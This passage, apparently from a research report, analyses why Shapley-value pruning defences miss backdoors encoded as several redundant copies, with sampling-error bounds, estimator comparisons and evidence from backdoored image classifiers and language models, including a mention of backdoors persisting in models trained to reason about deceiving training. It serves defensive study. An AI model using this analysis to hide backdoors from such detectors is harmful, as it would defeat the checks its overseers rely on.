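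Collapse may be gradual rather than sudden, as it was when heads were removed at random in the attention-head experiment. Suppose the ASR falls in a straight line and reaches zero when a fraction q of the units has been removed. The last copy can then receive credit only for the ASR that remains when it is removed. If all k copies are removed before the ASR reaches zero, the last is removed, on average, k/(k+1) of the way to that point, when 1/(k+1) of the ASR remains. For three copies in Inception-v3, the extra credit is then 1.4 times the background, compared with 5.7 times for a sudden collapse at the same point, so a gradual decline makes the copies even harder to find.

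### Collapsed networks that output the target class

The collapse model also assumes that a broken network has an ASR of zero, which is wrong if the network gives every image the attacker's label. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, Saikumar and Varghese (2025) removed 90% of the weights from a small ten-class image classifier, which then put more than 99.4% of its inputs into a single class.

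Saikumar and Varghese attribute the collapse to a loss of variation in the signals passing through the network. Removing weights makes each layer's output vary less from image to image, and the normalisation layers don't correct for this because they still use means and variances from the intact network. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance it receives, only about 7% is left at the end, and the final layer receives nearly the same input for different images. Saikumar and Varghese removed the smallest weights, whereas a Shapley calculation removes random filters, so the details may differ. Recomputing the normalisation statistics raised accuracy from 11.79% to 49.16%, so the method of ablation affects how soon a network collapses.

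The single class might be the attacker's target, but the reason to expect this is weak. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to approach the best single guess for someone who can't see the input. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that this happens in networks with high-dimensional inputs, while other networks can give increasingly extreme outputs instead. For a classifier, this guess favours the most common training label, and poisoning makes the target label more common. If an attacker relabels 1% of the images in a balanced ten-class dataset, drawn evenly from all the classes, the target's share rises from 10% to 10.9%. Neither paper tested networks with missing units, and other effects of the damage could easily outweigh such a small difference.

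If the collapsed network does output the target class, the copies have an advantage. While a copy is still active, the ASR is 100% both before and after the collapse, so the unit whose removal causes the collapse gets no credit. If all the copies have already been removed, the ASR rises from 0 to 100% at the collapse, and that unit gets a negative contribution. The copies keep their q^k/k each and have the only positive scores, just as they do after subtracting accuracy. This advantage may not last if the network changes its default class as more units are removed, as Ghorbani and Zou's SqueezeNet seems to have done. Each switch into or out of the target class then gives blame or credit to the unit removed at that moment.

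For some attacks, a broken network counts as a successful attack by definition. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested fine-pruning on detectors, which are networks that find and label objects in pictures. Against attacks that make objects disappear, the ASR rose steadily with more pruning, as one would expect if the damaged detector was missing more objects anyway. Against the backdoors overall, the ASR on three detectors fell below 50% only after the pruning threshold passed 50% to 70%, and by then the detectors performed very badly on clean pictures. The paper attributes that fall to the collapse of the detector, not to removal of the backdoor.

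## Estimating the values from sampled orderings

The calculations so far assume exact Shapley values, but a defender has to estimate them. ShapPruning estimates them from 50 orderings of a network's units, and TTBD from 40. Redundancy makes the estimates less reliable, because each copy gets credit in fewer orderings as the number of copies grows.

### Why exact values are out of reach

The Shapley formula uses the payoffs of all 2ⁿ coalitions, and for the 4,810 neurons of ResNet-18 that number has 1,448 digits. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, note that exact calculation is NP-hard unless the payoff function has some special structure, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. A simple payoff rule isn't necessarily enough. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) proves that the calculation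 is intractable even for a game built from the knapsack problem, in which items must be chosen to fit within a weight limit. The values for the toy backdoors can be calculated exactly only because their units are few or identical.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact Shapley values for neural networks on datasets where this was previously infeasible, but its players are the network's input features, not its thousands of neurons.

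### Averaging over random orderings

Castro, Gómez and Tejada proposed estimating the values by sampling in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Applied to a backdoored network, the method has four steps:

1. Put all the units in a random order, with every order equally likely.
2. Measure the ASR of the intact network, then remove the units one at a time in that order, measuring the ASR after each removal.
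3. Record each fall in ASR as the marginal contribution of the unit just removed.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each unit's marginal contributions.

One ordering gives a marginal contribution for every unit. It takes n + 1 measurements rather than 2n, because the ASR after one removal is also the ASR before the next.

The estimates are unbiased, though any single estimate can be far off. A Shapley value is the average marginal contribution over all orders, so the contribution from a randomly chosen order equals that average in expectation.

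Efficiency and the null-player axiom hold in every sample, because the contributions in each ordering add up to the total change in ASR and a null player always contributes zero. Symmetry holds only on average, so two identical copies will usually get different estimates. As *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2026) points out, no number of orderings can strictly rank two players whose exact values are equal.

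### How large the errors can be

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, work out how many orderings guarantee a given accuracy. Let r be the range of a unit's marginal contributions, from smallest to largest. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, then says that the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of orderings T satisfies

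T ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If removing a unit never raises the ASR, r is at most 1. Estimating one unit's value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence then takes 18,445 orderings. With 50 orderings, the estimate is only guaranteed to be within 0.19. A defender also needs all the estimates to be accurate at once. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) gives a bound for this that, in effect, replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2n/δ). For ResNet-18, the guarantee from 50 orderings weakens to 0.35. Five fully redundant copies have values of 0.2 each, so 50 orderings aren't guaranteed to distinguish them from idle units.

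These bounds cover the worst case, and the real errors are often smaller. In the m-of-k game, a trigger unit's marginal contribution is 1 with probability 1/k and 0 otherwise, so its variance is (1/k)(1 − 1/k). The typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true value, is therefore

√((k − 1)/T)

With 50 sampled orderings, the relative standard error is 42% for ten trigger units and 99% for 50 units. Reducing it to 10% takes 900 orderings for ten units and 4,900 for 50 units. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) reports a similar problem for groups of classifiers that vote. Sampling recovered most of the rankings well, but in some cases the correlation with the exact ranking was below 0.3, and relative errors were large where the values were small.

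Maleki and colleagues also criticise the error bound in the 2009 paper because it treats the average as normally distributed, which is strictly true only as the number of samples goes to infinity. The approximation can fail badly for redundant copies. If a copy gets no credit in any of 50 sampled orderings, its recorded contributions are all zero, and so is their variance. A defender who puts that variance into the normal formula gets a margin of error of zero and would conclude with complete confidence that the copy does nothing.

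### How many copies get any credit

When any one copy is enough for the attack, each ordering credits exactly one copy, the last to go. A given copy misses out with probability 1 − 1/k in each ordering, so after T orderings the expected number of copies with no credit is

k(1 − 1/k)^T

Under the same model, crediting every copy takes k(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) orderings on average. When j copies still have no credit, the next ordering credits one of them with probability j/k, so crediting one more copy takes k/j orderings on average. Adding these up for j = 1 to k gives the total.

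| Copies (k) | No credit after 40 orderings (TTBD) | No credit after 50 orderings (ShapPruning) | Orderings needed to credit all, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 29 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 72 |
| 50 | 22 | 18 | 225 |
| 100 | 67 | 61 | 519 |

Both defences sample enough orderings for up to about ten copies, but not for 50. The 18 copies without credit score exactly zero, the same as idle units, even though any one of them is enough to keep the ASR at 100%.

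A defender who can measure the ASR on the real trigger can avoid this by working in rounds. The first 50 orderings credit about 32 of the 50 copies. The defender prunes those and samples 50 new orderings of the remaining network, which credit all but about one of the other 18 copies. A third round finds the last one, for a total of at most 150 orderings, compared with an average of 225 when the defender does all the sampling before pruning.

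The table also holds if the attack needs more than one trigger unit, because each ordering still credits exactly one unit. In that case, missing some trigger units matters less. For example, finding 32 of 50 is enough if the attack needs at least 19, because only 18 are missed.

This model is somewhat pessimistic. In a real network, the ASR can fall over several removals, so one ordering can credit several copies.

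### Stopping an ordering early

Measuring the ASR after every removal is slow, and most of the measurements are taken after the network has stopped working. Ghorbani and Zou therefore use early truncation, which stops each ordering once performance drops below a threshold and assigns a marginal contribution of zero to every unit not yet removed. The threshold for Inception-v3 was 20% accuracy, and truncation skipped more than 90% of the measurements in each ordering. The threshold for SqueezeNet was 60%, which the network can score by giving every face the more common label.

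Truncation changes the estimates only slightly if performance never recovers after the cut-off. The estimates no longer add up to the full payoff, but they fall short only by the performance left when the ordering stopped.

For a redundant backdoor, the collapse itself is a much bigger problem than the truncation. In the earlier collapse model, where the network fails once a fraction q of its units is gone, the probability that an ordering credits a copy for its own role is only about q^k. With q = 0.1 and three copies it is 0.001, so the chance that 50 orderings credit any copy in this way is

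1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%

With 40 orderings, the chance is 3.9%. After 50 orderings, it would be over 99% for a single trigger unit, but one spare copy would lower it to 39%.

In the other 95% of cases, every ordering credits whichever unit was removed when the collapse occurred. The defender gets a list of about 50 units that have nearly equal scores and almost certainly have no connection to the trigger.

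Sampling more orderings improves the estimates slowly. In a network with 17,000 filters, 5,000 orderings would give each of the three copies about two credits, but about 600 unrelated filters would also get two or more by chance.

### Bandit sampling

Ghorbani and Zou save further time by concentrating on the units that might belong at the top of the ranking. They treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's Shapley value. To find the top 100 filters, it continues sampling a filter only while the hundredth-largest estimate lies inside that filter's interval, allowing for a small tolerance, and it stops when no such filter remains.

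The intervals come from the empirical Bernstein bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error after t samples is no more than

√(2V ln(2/δ)/t) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(t − 1))

V is the variance of the filter's recorded contributions, and R is the range they could cover, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1. When all the samples so far are zero, the second term keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width, as it would under the normal formula, which would wrongly imply that the estimate is exact.

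On SqueezeNet, the bandit algorithm needed 8.7% as many samples as plain Monte Carlo sampling. Plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit algorithm took fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The Shapley values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

That saving appears only in long runs. After 50 samples, with δ = 0.05, the second term alone is still 0.18. Unless the values at the top of the ranking are larger than that, the algorithm can't rule out any filter, and it samples all of them as plain Monte Carlo would.

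Redundancy also creates ties at the cutoff. If the defender asks for the top 30 units and 50 units are identical copies, the thirtieth and thirty-first have the same Shapley value, so more samples can't separate them. The algorithm then stops only when the intervals are narrower than its tolerance. Kolpaczki and colleagues count any choice among tied players as correct, which is reasonable for explaining a prediction. But a defender who prunes 30 of the 50 copies gets a perfect score by that standard, even though the remaining 20 keep the backdoor working.

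### Newer estimators

Kolpaczki and colleagues argue that finding the top players is a different problem from estimating every value. It depends on the differences between players' estimates, which are less noisy if the players are measured against the same coalitions. Their method, Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS), picks a coalition size at random from 0 to n, then a random coalition S of that size. It switches each unit in turn, off if it was in S and on if it was not, and records how the payoff changes. A round takes n + 1 measurements, the same number as an ordering.

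CMCS handles fully redundant copies well. Choosing S is like cutting a random ordering at a random point. The cut is equally likely to fall in any of the k + 1 positions relative to the copies, so S contains no copies with probability 1/(k + 1). When that happens, switching on any copy raises the ASR from 0 to 100%, so all k copies get credit in that round. With 50 copies, this happens once in 51 rounds on average, whereas ordinary sampling takes 225 orderings to credit them all.

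The advantage disappears if the network collapses, because S then has to contain at least 90% of all units and no more than one of the copies. With three copies, only about one round in a thousand gives credit to any copy, which is about the same as with ordinary orderings.

Guarantees also require many measurements. Kolpaczki and colleagues tested a variant that uses a stopping rule from *SHAP@k* (2023), which ends the sampling once the confidence intervals of the leading players and the rest overlap by no more than a set tolerance. In a game with 14 players from a text-sentiment task, finding the top five with 99% confidence took an average of 568,261 payoff measurements. Fourteen players form only 16,384 coalitions, so measuring each one once would have given the exact answer with far fewer measurements. In a game with 20 players, which has roughly a million coalitions, the method needed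 only about 16,000 measurements.

Another common technique pairs each ordering with its reverse. According to *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026), this reduces the variance only if a player's contributions in the two orders are negatively correlated. Copies meet this condition, because no copy can be both first and last. But with 50 copies, 25 such pairs leave an average of 18.0 copies without credit, only slightly fewer than the 18.2 left by 50 independent orderings.

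Other methods lower the average error. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) combine sampling with a simpler payoff function whose values are easy to compute. Their method's error was up to 11 times lower than that of a standard permutation-sampling method. Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove in *Adalina* that the number of measurements needed for a given total error grows only in proportion to the number of players. Total error here is the square root of the summed squared errors, which can be small even when the estimates miss the whole backdoor. If all 50 copies have a true value of 0.02 but are estimated at zero, the total error is only about 0.14.

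None of these methods avoids the basic problem with collapse. The copies' effect is detectable only when nearly all of them are off and the network still works, and random coalitions rarely meet both conditions.

### ShapPruning's discarding threshold

Guan and colleagues also stop each ordering early, once the ASR falls below a threshold such as 20%. They leave the remaining units out of that ordering's results instead of recording zeros for them, so each unit's score is its average contribution over only the orderings in which it came before the cut-off. They argue that recording zeros would underestimate an important neuron that happened to come late, especially with few orderings.

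This works very well for a single trigger unit. If the network collapses at q = 0.1, the unit is removed before the collapse in about 10% of orderings, and each time the ASR falls from 100% to zero. Discarding the other orderings gives an average of exactly 1 however often the unit came early, whereas recording them as zeros gives an average of about 0.1 that varies with how often it did.

The threshold is much less helpful for finding copies. A unit is removed before the collapse in only about five of 50 orderings, so its score is an average of about five numbers. For each of three copies, those numbers are nearly always zero because another copy is still active. In the collapse model, discarding multiplies the expected scores of both copies and unrelated units by about 1/q, so it doesn't move the copies up the ranking.

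The resulting scores can also violate efficiency and additivity. Efficiency fails, for example, with a single trigger unit and q = 0.1, where the scores add up to about ten times the ASR to be divided. Additivity fails because the cut-off depends on the payoff. Two payoffs and their sum can each reach the threshold at a different point in the same ordering, so their scores can be averages over different sets of orderings.

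### Removing the likeliest units first

The discarding threshold leaves few measurements for each unit, so ShapPruning gives more of them to the units that matter most. The first 30 orderings are random. After that, ShapPruning uses an epsilon-greedy strategy, a standard way to balance exploiting what looks best with exploring the alternatives. It splits the units into two groups, those with the highest scores so far and the rest. It builds each new ordering one unit at a time, choosing from the high-scoring group with probability 1 − ε and from the other group with probability ε. When Guan and colleagues compared ShapPruning with the bandit method, they set ε to 0.5 for orderings 30 to 40 and to 0.3 after that.

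Its effect on a redundant backdoor depends on whether the favoured group contains every copy. Suppose a network has 4,810 units, 50 of them favoured, and collapses after any 481 are removed. The favoured units are all gone after roughly 70 to 100 removals, long before the collapse. If they include every copy, then in practically every ordering the last copy is removed while the network still works, and that copy gets full credit. With random orderings and three copies, this happens in one ordering in a thousand.

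If the group is missing one copy, the favoured copies are removed early while the missing one keeps the attack working, so they usually get no credit. Only about 9% of the units outside the group are removed before the collapse, so the missing copy is still active at that point in about 91% of orderings. In the other orderings, it is usually the last copy removed and gets the credit itself. If the defender updates the groups after every ordering, the missing copy can then be added to the group. The chance that it is removed before the collapse at least once in 20 greedy orderings is about 85%. If two copies are missing, the chance that both are removed before the collapse in the same ordering, at least once in 20, is only about 15%.

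The greedy stage therefore works well once the random stage has found nearly all the copies. With three copies and q = 0.1, though, there is a 97% chance that none of them receives any credit in 30 random orderings, so the greedy stage usually starts with no copies identified.

Greedy ordering helps remove false leads. A unit that got its credit by chance at a collapse is now removed early, when its removal changes nothing, so its average falls. But the averages of favoured copies also fall while another copy is missing from the favoured units, so the defender can't tell the two cases apart.

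Greedy orderings are not uniformly random, and *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) shows that averaging over non-uniform orderings estimates a different value from Shapley's. Symmetry can then fail. If copy A is in the favoured group and the identical copy B is not, A usually goes first and gets nothing, while B gets any credit. Additivity can also fail, because the payoff determines which units the defender favours and therefore the orderings. The null player axiom still holds, since a unit that never changes the ASR scores zero in any order.

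### The test against 5,000 orderings

Guan and colleagues tested these shortcuts by comparing rankings from 50 orderings with a reference ranking from 5,000 Monte Carlo orderings. Of ShapPruning's top 50 neurons, 46 were among the reference's top 70, compared with only 27 for the bandit method. Guan and colleagues attribute the bandit method's result to its cautious error bounds, which is plausible because the Bernstein intervals are still wide after 50 samples.

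A score of 46 out of 50 is far above chance, since a random choice from thousands of neurons would include about one of the reference's top 70. It also suggests that the all-or-nothing models are too pessimistic for this network. If each ordering credited only one unit, 50 orderings could credit at most 50 units, and it would be surprising if nearly all of them were in the reference's top 70. More likely, the ASR fell over several removals in each ordering, so many units got partial credit.

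However, the test measures agreement with a longer estimate, not with a known list of trigger units, and a reference from 5,000 orderings can also miss copies. In the collapse model with q = 0.1 and five copies, 5,000 orderings have about a 5% chance of crediting any copy for its own role, the same chance that 50 orderings have with three copies. Two rankings could therefore agree almost perfectly while both miss the same redundant backdoor.

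## How redundantly real backdoors are encoded

The calculations about copies matter in practice only if real networks contain several copies of a backdoor. Checking this directly would require finding every set of units that can carry out the attack alone, but there are too many possible sets to test. The available evidence is less direct and comes from measuring which units react to the trigger, from pruning, and from ablating parts of language models. Nearly all of it concerns backdoors that researchers planted.

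### Trigger-activated change

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger, so they can measure how each unit reacts to it. Trigger-activated change (TAC) compares a unit's output on a clean image with its output on the same image after the true trigger is added:

TAC of unit i = average over clean images x of ‖output of i on x with the trigger − output of i on x‖

For a single neuron, the bars stand for the absolute difference. A filter outputs a grid of numbers, so for a filter they stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences across the grid.

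Redundancy doesn't lower a copy's TAC. If three copies each output 0 on clean images and 10 on triggered ones, each has a TAC of 10, even though all three have a leave-one-out score of zero. The tests of Shapley defences lacked a separate list of likely trigger units to compare with the ranking, and TAC could provide one.

The list would be imperfect because TAC measures a unit's reaction to the trigger, not its effect on the output. For example, an edge detector reacts to the border of a sticker whether or not the attack depends on that edge. TAC also ignores the direction of the change, so a unit that suppresses the attack can score as highly as one that promotes it.

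Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that TAC isn't a practical defence, because the defender doesn't have the trigger. A defender could substitute a reconstructed trigger, but TAC, like ShapPruning, could then miss copies of the backdoor that don't respond to it.

### Twelve attacks and four pruning defences

Xu and colleagues plotted the TAC of 512 units in networks with various backdoors and found that some units had much higher values than any in a clean network. They concluded that common attacks leave a few prominent backdoor units, even when the trigger is invisible to people.

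They then ran four pruning defences against twelve attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10. The first was fine-pruning. The second, Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning, perturbs the weights to find neurons that set off the backdoor. The third, CLP, needs no data. It estimates from the weights how strongly each filter can amplify a small change in its input, and removes the most sensitive filters. The fourth, RNP, makes the network unlearn and then relearn its ordinary task, which exposes neurons that aren't needed for that task.

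The table gives the results for eight of the attacks, all of which had an ASR above 97% before pruning.

| Attack | Average ASR after the four defences | ASR after fine-pruning | Lowest ASR after any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 33.90% | 71.71% | 1.06% |
| Blend | 39.71% | 99.99% | 0.33% |
| WaNet | 2.59% | 4.60% | 0.49% |
| Input-Aware | 0.77% | 1.22% | 0.42% |
| LC | 37.99% | 93.57% | 0.38% |
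| DFBA | 5.01% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Adap-blend | 66.10% | 95.50% | 1.56% |
| Narcissus | 84.53% | 96.54% | 49.18% |

The averages make some of these backdoors look harder to prune than they are. Fine-pruning left Blend almost untouched, but adversarial neuron pruning nearly eliminated it. For eleven of the twelve attacks, at least one of the four defences reduced the ASR to about 6% or less, usually with a modest loss of clean accuracy. The exception was Narcissus, which none of them removed. The loss was larger for Adap-blend, where the defence that removed the backdoor also cut clean accuracy from 92.74% to 78.63%.

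These results are good evidence that a defender can often separate the trigger units from the rest of the network, but weaker evidence about whether the backdoor is encoded redundantly. CLP scores each filter from its weights alone, so it can find ten copies as easily as one. A low ASR after pruning could therefore mean that the network had a single trigger unit or several that could each carry the attack alone.

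The TAC plots suggest that the backdoor has only a few copies, but whether a Shapley ranking would work depends on how many. In the earlier collapse model of a network like Inception-v3, two copies stand out clearly from the background but four do not. Xu and colleagues did not test how many of the prominent units a defender has to remove to stop each attack.

DFBA is the only attack in the table whose encoding is known in advance. The attacker builds it by hand as a path through the network, with one neuron in every layer except the output layer. Deleting any neuron on the path should break the backdoor, so it has no redundancy. As expected, it did badly against pruning. It did much better against five defences that retrain the network, which left an average ASR of 54.59%.

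The same attack can also be easy to prune in one network and hard in another. On CIFAR10, CLP reduced the ASR of WaNet to 2.12% and that of Input-Aware to 0.74%, but on a 200-class subset of ImageNet it left them at 99.78% and 84.49%. The larger task may lead to a different encoding, or CLP's cut-off may suit CIFAR10 better.

Xu and colleagues deliberately spread a backdoor over many units, and its attack success rate (ASR) still averaged about 92% after the four pruning defences. However, none of the 17 defences in their survey uses Shapley values.

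### Backdoors in neurons that also do ordinary work

An older experiment was much less encouraging. Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained networks to recognise attacks in internet traffic. Each network had five layers of 512 neurons. The trigger was a tiny variation in a packet field that normally stays constant within a connection, and it made the network classify malicious traffic as harmless almost every time.

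Bachl and colleagues pruned the least active neurons first, trying the first layer, the last layer and all layers together. The backdoor remained in every case, and accuracy on normal traffic fell when they pruned too many neurons. They then measured activity by how often each neuron fired instead of how strongly, checked whether dropout was the cause, and reversed the backdoor so that it made harmless traffic look malicious. Pruning still failed to remove the backdoor in all of these tests.

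To find out why, Bachl and colleagues measured the correlation between each neuron's activity and the presence of the trigger. If some neurons served only the backdoor and the others only normal traffic, the correlations should be close to 1 or 0. Many were in between, so they inferred that most neurons served both purposes.

That inference is plausible but uncertain. Correlation alone can't identify trigger neurons, because a neuron can respond to the trigger without affecting the decision. The first layer also seemed to matter more than the others. Pruning part of it and then retraining for one pass through the clean data noticeably weakened the backdoor on one of the two datasets. Bachl and colleagues attributed this to the trigger being simple.

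*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The attacker leaves the labels of the poisoned examples unchanged. The defense pruned the neurons that fired least on clean data until accuracy had fallen by four points. This lowered the ASR by at most 28 percentage points, and sometimes not at all. The largest falls varied too much between runs to count as a reliable effect. The paper attributes the failure of pruning to the network having to learn the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use.

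Both experiments ranked neurons by how little they did on clean data. That ranking failed because the trigger units were not dormant, but a better ranking might still have found them. LC, which also leaves labels unchanged, kept an ASR of 93.57% after fine-pruning, but CLP reduced the ASR to 0.38%. Blend shows the same pattern. A failed fine-pruning test therefore doesn't show that a backdoor is redundant, or even that pruning can't remove it.

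Overlap with ordinary processing is also different from redundancy. A network could have a single trigger unit that also recognises wheels, and pruning it would end the attack but somewhat reduce clean accuracy. For a Shapley defence, overlap makes the selectivity test harder to pass, whereas redundant copies reduce the score of each trigger unit. The two problems can occur together, and the intrusion-detection results don't show whether they did.

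### What dropout does to Shapley values

Researchers can use dropout to vary redundancy deliberately and see how the scores change. Ghorbani and Zou trained their second SqueezeNet with a dropout probability of 0.5. It reached 95.0% accuracy on the face photographs, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary version.

The network trained with dropout had Shapley values more tightly clustered around zero. A network's Shapley values must add up to the difference in accuracy between the intact network and the fully ablated one. The two intact networks had similar accuracies, so unless their fully ablated versions scored very differently, the average value per filter can't have changed much. The tighter cluster therefore suggests that dropout divided the total more evenly among the filters, as one would expect if more filters could stand in for one another.

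Removing its most valuable filters also damaged the network less. But removing the top 30, about 1% of its 2,976 filters, still destroyed its performance. The ranking therefore identified a set of filters that the network needed to function, even though the scores were small.

This is only somewhat encouraging for Shapley defences, because the payoff was accuracy on the whole task. A defender can destroy that accuracy by removing a few filters that everything else depends on, without finding any of the copies. In the shared-unit game, these filters rise to the top of the ranking as the number of copies grows, but a backdoor defence has to keep them. Ghorbani and Zou didn't test whether any of the 30 filters duplicated one another, and they didn't repeat the experiment with a backdoor.

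### Attention heads in language models

The clearest evidence against perfect copies in a language model comes from *Backdoor Collapse*, where ablating a single attention head lowered the ASR by between 38.2% and 60.2% across three triggers in one model, a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B. Each ablation made the head spread its attention evenly over the preceding text instead of setting its output to zero, so the head still passed on information but could no longer pick out the trigger.

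For the attacker's original trigger, removing any one head in the most important layer lowered the ASR by 39.8% to 43.2%. The individual drops for any three heads add up to more than 100%, so the heads seem to depend on one another, as in a backdoor that needs most of its trigger units. General damage to the layer could also produce such similar drops.

*Backdoor Collapse* reports that training two more backdoors into the same model changed how the original one was encoded. The most important layer for the original trigger moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where ablating a single head reduced the trigger's ASR by about 94% on average. The trigger phrase stayed the same, so redundancy seems to depend on the model's training and not just on the choice of trigger.

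Other work found heads that looked more like duplicates. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li et al., 2025) compared how the heads of backdoored Llama 2 models distributed their attention over a prompt. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two heads divide their attention in the same proportions. The table gives the similarity that only the most similar 1% of head pairs exceeded.

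| Attack | Clean text | Text with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.9149 | 0.9921 |
| HiddenKiller | 0.8854 | 0.9717 |
| CBA | 0.9298 | 0.9954 |

Jin and colleagues suggest that many heads attend to the trigger and largely ignore the rest of the text because the trigger is the simplest clue to the required answer. But heads that attend to the same words needn't be copies, because each head also transforms what it reads before passing it on. One might raise the score of the attacker's output while another does nothing useful. Even if they all raise that score, the attack may need all of them. Similar attention is equally consistent with the toy network in which each unit adds 10 points and the one in which each adds 2.5.

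### Neurons in language models

The pruning method of Li, Han and colleagues comes close to using TAC as a defence. It searches for strings that act like the trigger, selects neurons whose average activity changes sharply when one of these strings is present, and scales down those neurons' weights. The recovered strings worked about as well as the attacker's phrases, although most were gibberish that did not resemble them.

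Across five models, this reduced the average ASR from 65.18% to 2.90% with the recovered strings and to 2.52% with the original triggers. The second figure matters more because it indicates that the recovered strings activated enough of the real trigger units for the defence to find them. The ASR on the recovered strings fell to 0.01% on Qwen3-8B but only to 9.39% on Llama 2.

The method alters 0.1% of neurons, which is several hundred in models of this size, so there could be many trigger units. Because Li and colleagues weakened all the selected neurons together, the result doesn't show how many of them the attack needed. The attack may have depended on a handful, with the rest only reacting to the trigger, or any small group of them may have been enough.

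The full method alters all three weight matrices in each block of neurons. When Li and colleagues left any one of the three unchanged, the ASR was higher on almost every model. Removing part of the mechanism therefore left part of the attack working. A redundant encoding would produce this result, but a backdoor with no spare units could also weaken gradually. In a second test, they reduced the weights almost to zero instead of to about a tenth of their size. This kept the ASR low but made the models much worse at coding and conversation, so at least some of the selected neurons also contributed to ordinary tasks.

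How widely a backdoor is distributed may also depend on the behaviour it produces. Hughes and colleagues expected backdoors to be less distributed than general ability, because a model learns them from a narrow set of examples. Their pruning results supported this for backdoors that switch off refusals, but not for those that make the tone hostile, which they judged to be at least as distributed as general ability. However, a distributed backdoor isn't necessarily redundant. If it needs every one of a thousand neurons, losing any one of them disables it.

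Backdoors can also survive attempts to train them away. Li and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues found them most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. But persistence isn't evidence that a backdoor has several copies, since DFBA has only one path and its attack success rate stayed at 100% after two of the five retraining defences.

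### Self-repair

If a network holds several copies of a behaviour, the behaviour can survive the ablation of one copy even when nothing else in the network changes. Removing one part of a network also changes the inputs to later parts, so their outputs can change too. Sometimes this change partly makes up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues gave the phenomenon its best-known name in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They asked a 7-billion-parameter model to complete factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer added to the original answer's score.

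In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, while most other attention layers barely changed. Some later blocks of neurons that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. These changes only partly made up for the ablation, which still reduced the score on average. The researchers found the effect surprising because the model had been trained without dropout, so nothing in its training had required it to cope with missing parts.

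The more recent *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating units were opposing the ablated unit all along, rather than switching on in response to the damage. Their opposition stops when that unit is silenced. The paper calls these compensating units counterweights.

They tested the idea on four language models that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting the core, they varied its signal λ in steps. The signal is 1 at its normal value, −1 at its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. The contribution of a later unit r then followed a straight line:

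E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the unit's contribution when λ is 0, and γ_r is a fixed slope. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, contributing less when the core's signal is strong and more when it is weak. If a unit switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump.

Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three values of λ and used them to predict the results at two values in between. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

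That is good evidence for a steady response within the normal range, though the line stops being straight when λ goes well below −1. It is not good evidence for how common counterweights are in general, because Ahmad and colleagues picked units whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, and they note that the ratio of counterweights to other units is specific to that selection. Neither study of self-repair covered backdoors.

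### Is self-repair the same as having copies?

Each measurement of v(S) runs the damaged network from the start, so it includes any compensation for the damage. That compensation may or may not be enough to keep the attack working.

Two simplified networks show the difference between a counterweight and a backup. In both, unit C adds 10 points to the attacker's class when the trigger is present, and a later unit D contributes 6 points less when C is active than when C is ablated. In the first network, D is a counterweight that contributes −6 when C is active and nothing when C is ablated. In the second, D is a backup that contributes nothing when C is active and 6 when C is ablated.

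| | D is a counterweight | D is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Points with C and D active | 4 | 10 |
| Points with only C active | 10 | 10 |
| Points with only D active | 0 | 6 |
| Points with neither active | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of C | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value of C | 7 | 7 |
| Leave-one-out score of D | −6 | 0 |
| Shapley value of D | −3 | 3 |

The payoff in the table is the number of points for the attacker's class. C has the same scores in both networks, and removing it lowers the payoff by 4 points instead of 10 in each. Someone who ablated only C would see the same amount of self-repair in both networks.

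Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points on every triggered input. Both attacks work while the networks are intact. Removing C stops the attack in the first network because no points are left, but the attack still works in the second because D's 6 points exceed the 3-point lead. With ASR as the payoff, C gets all the credit in the first network, while C and D get half each in the second, as two ordinary copies would.

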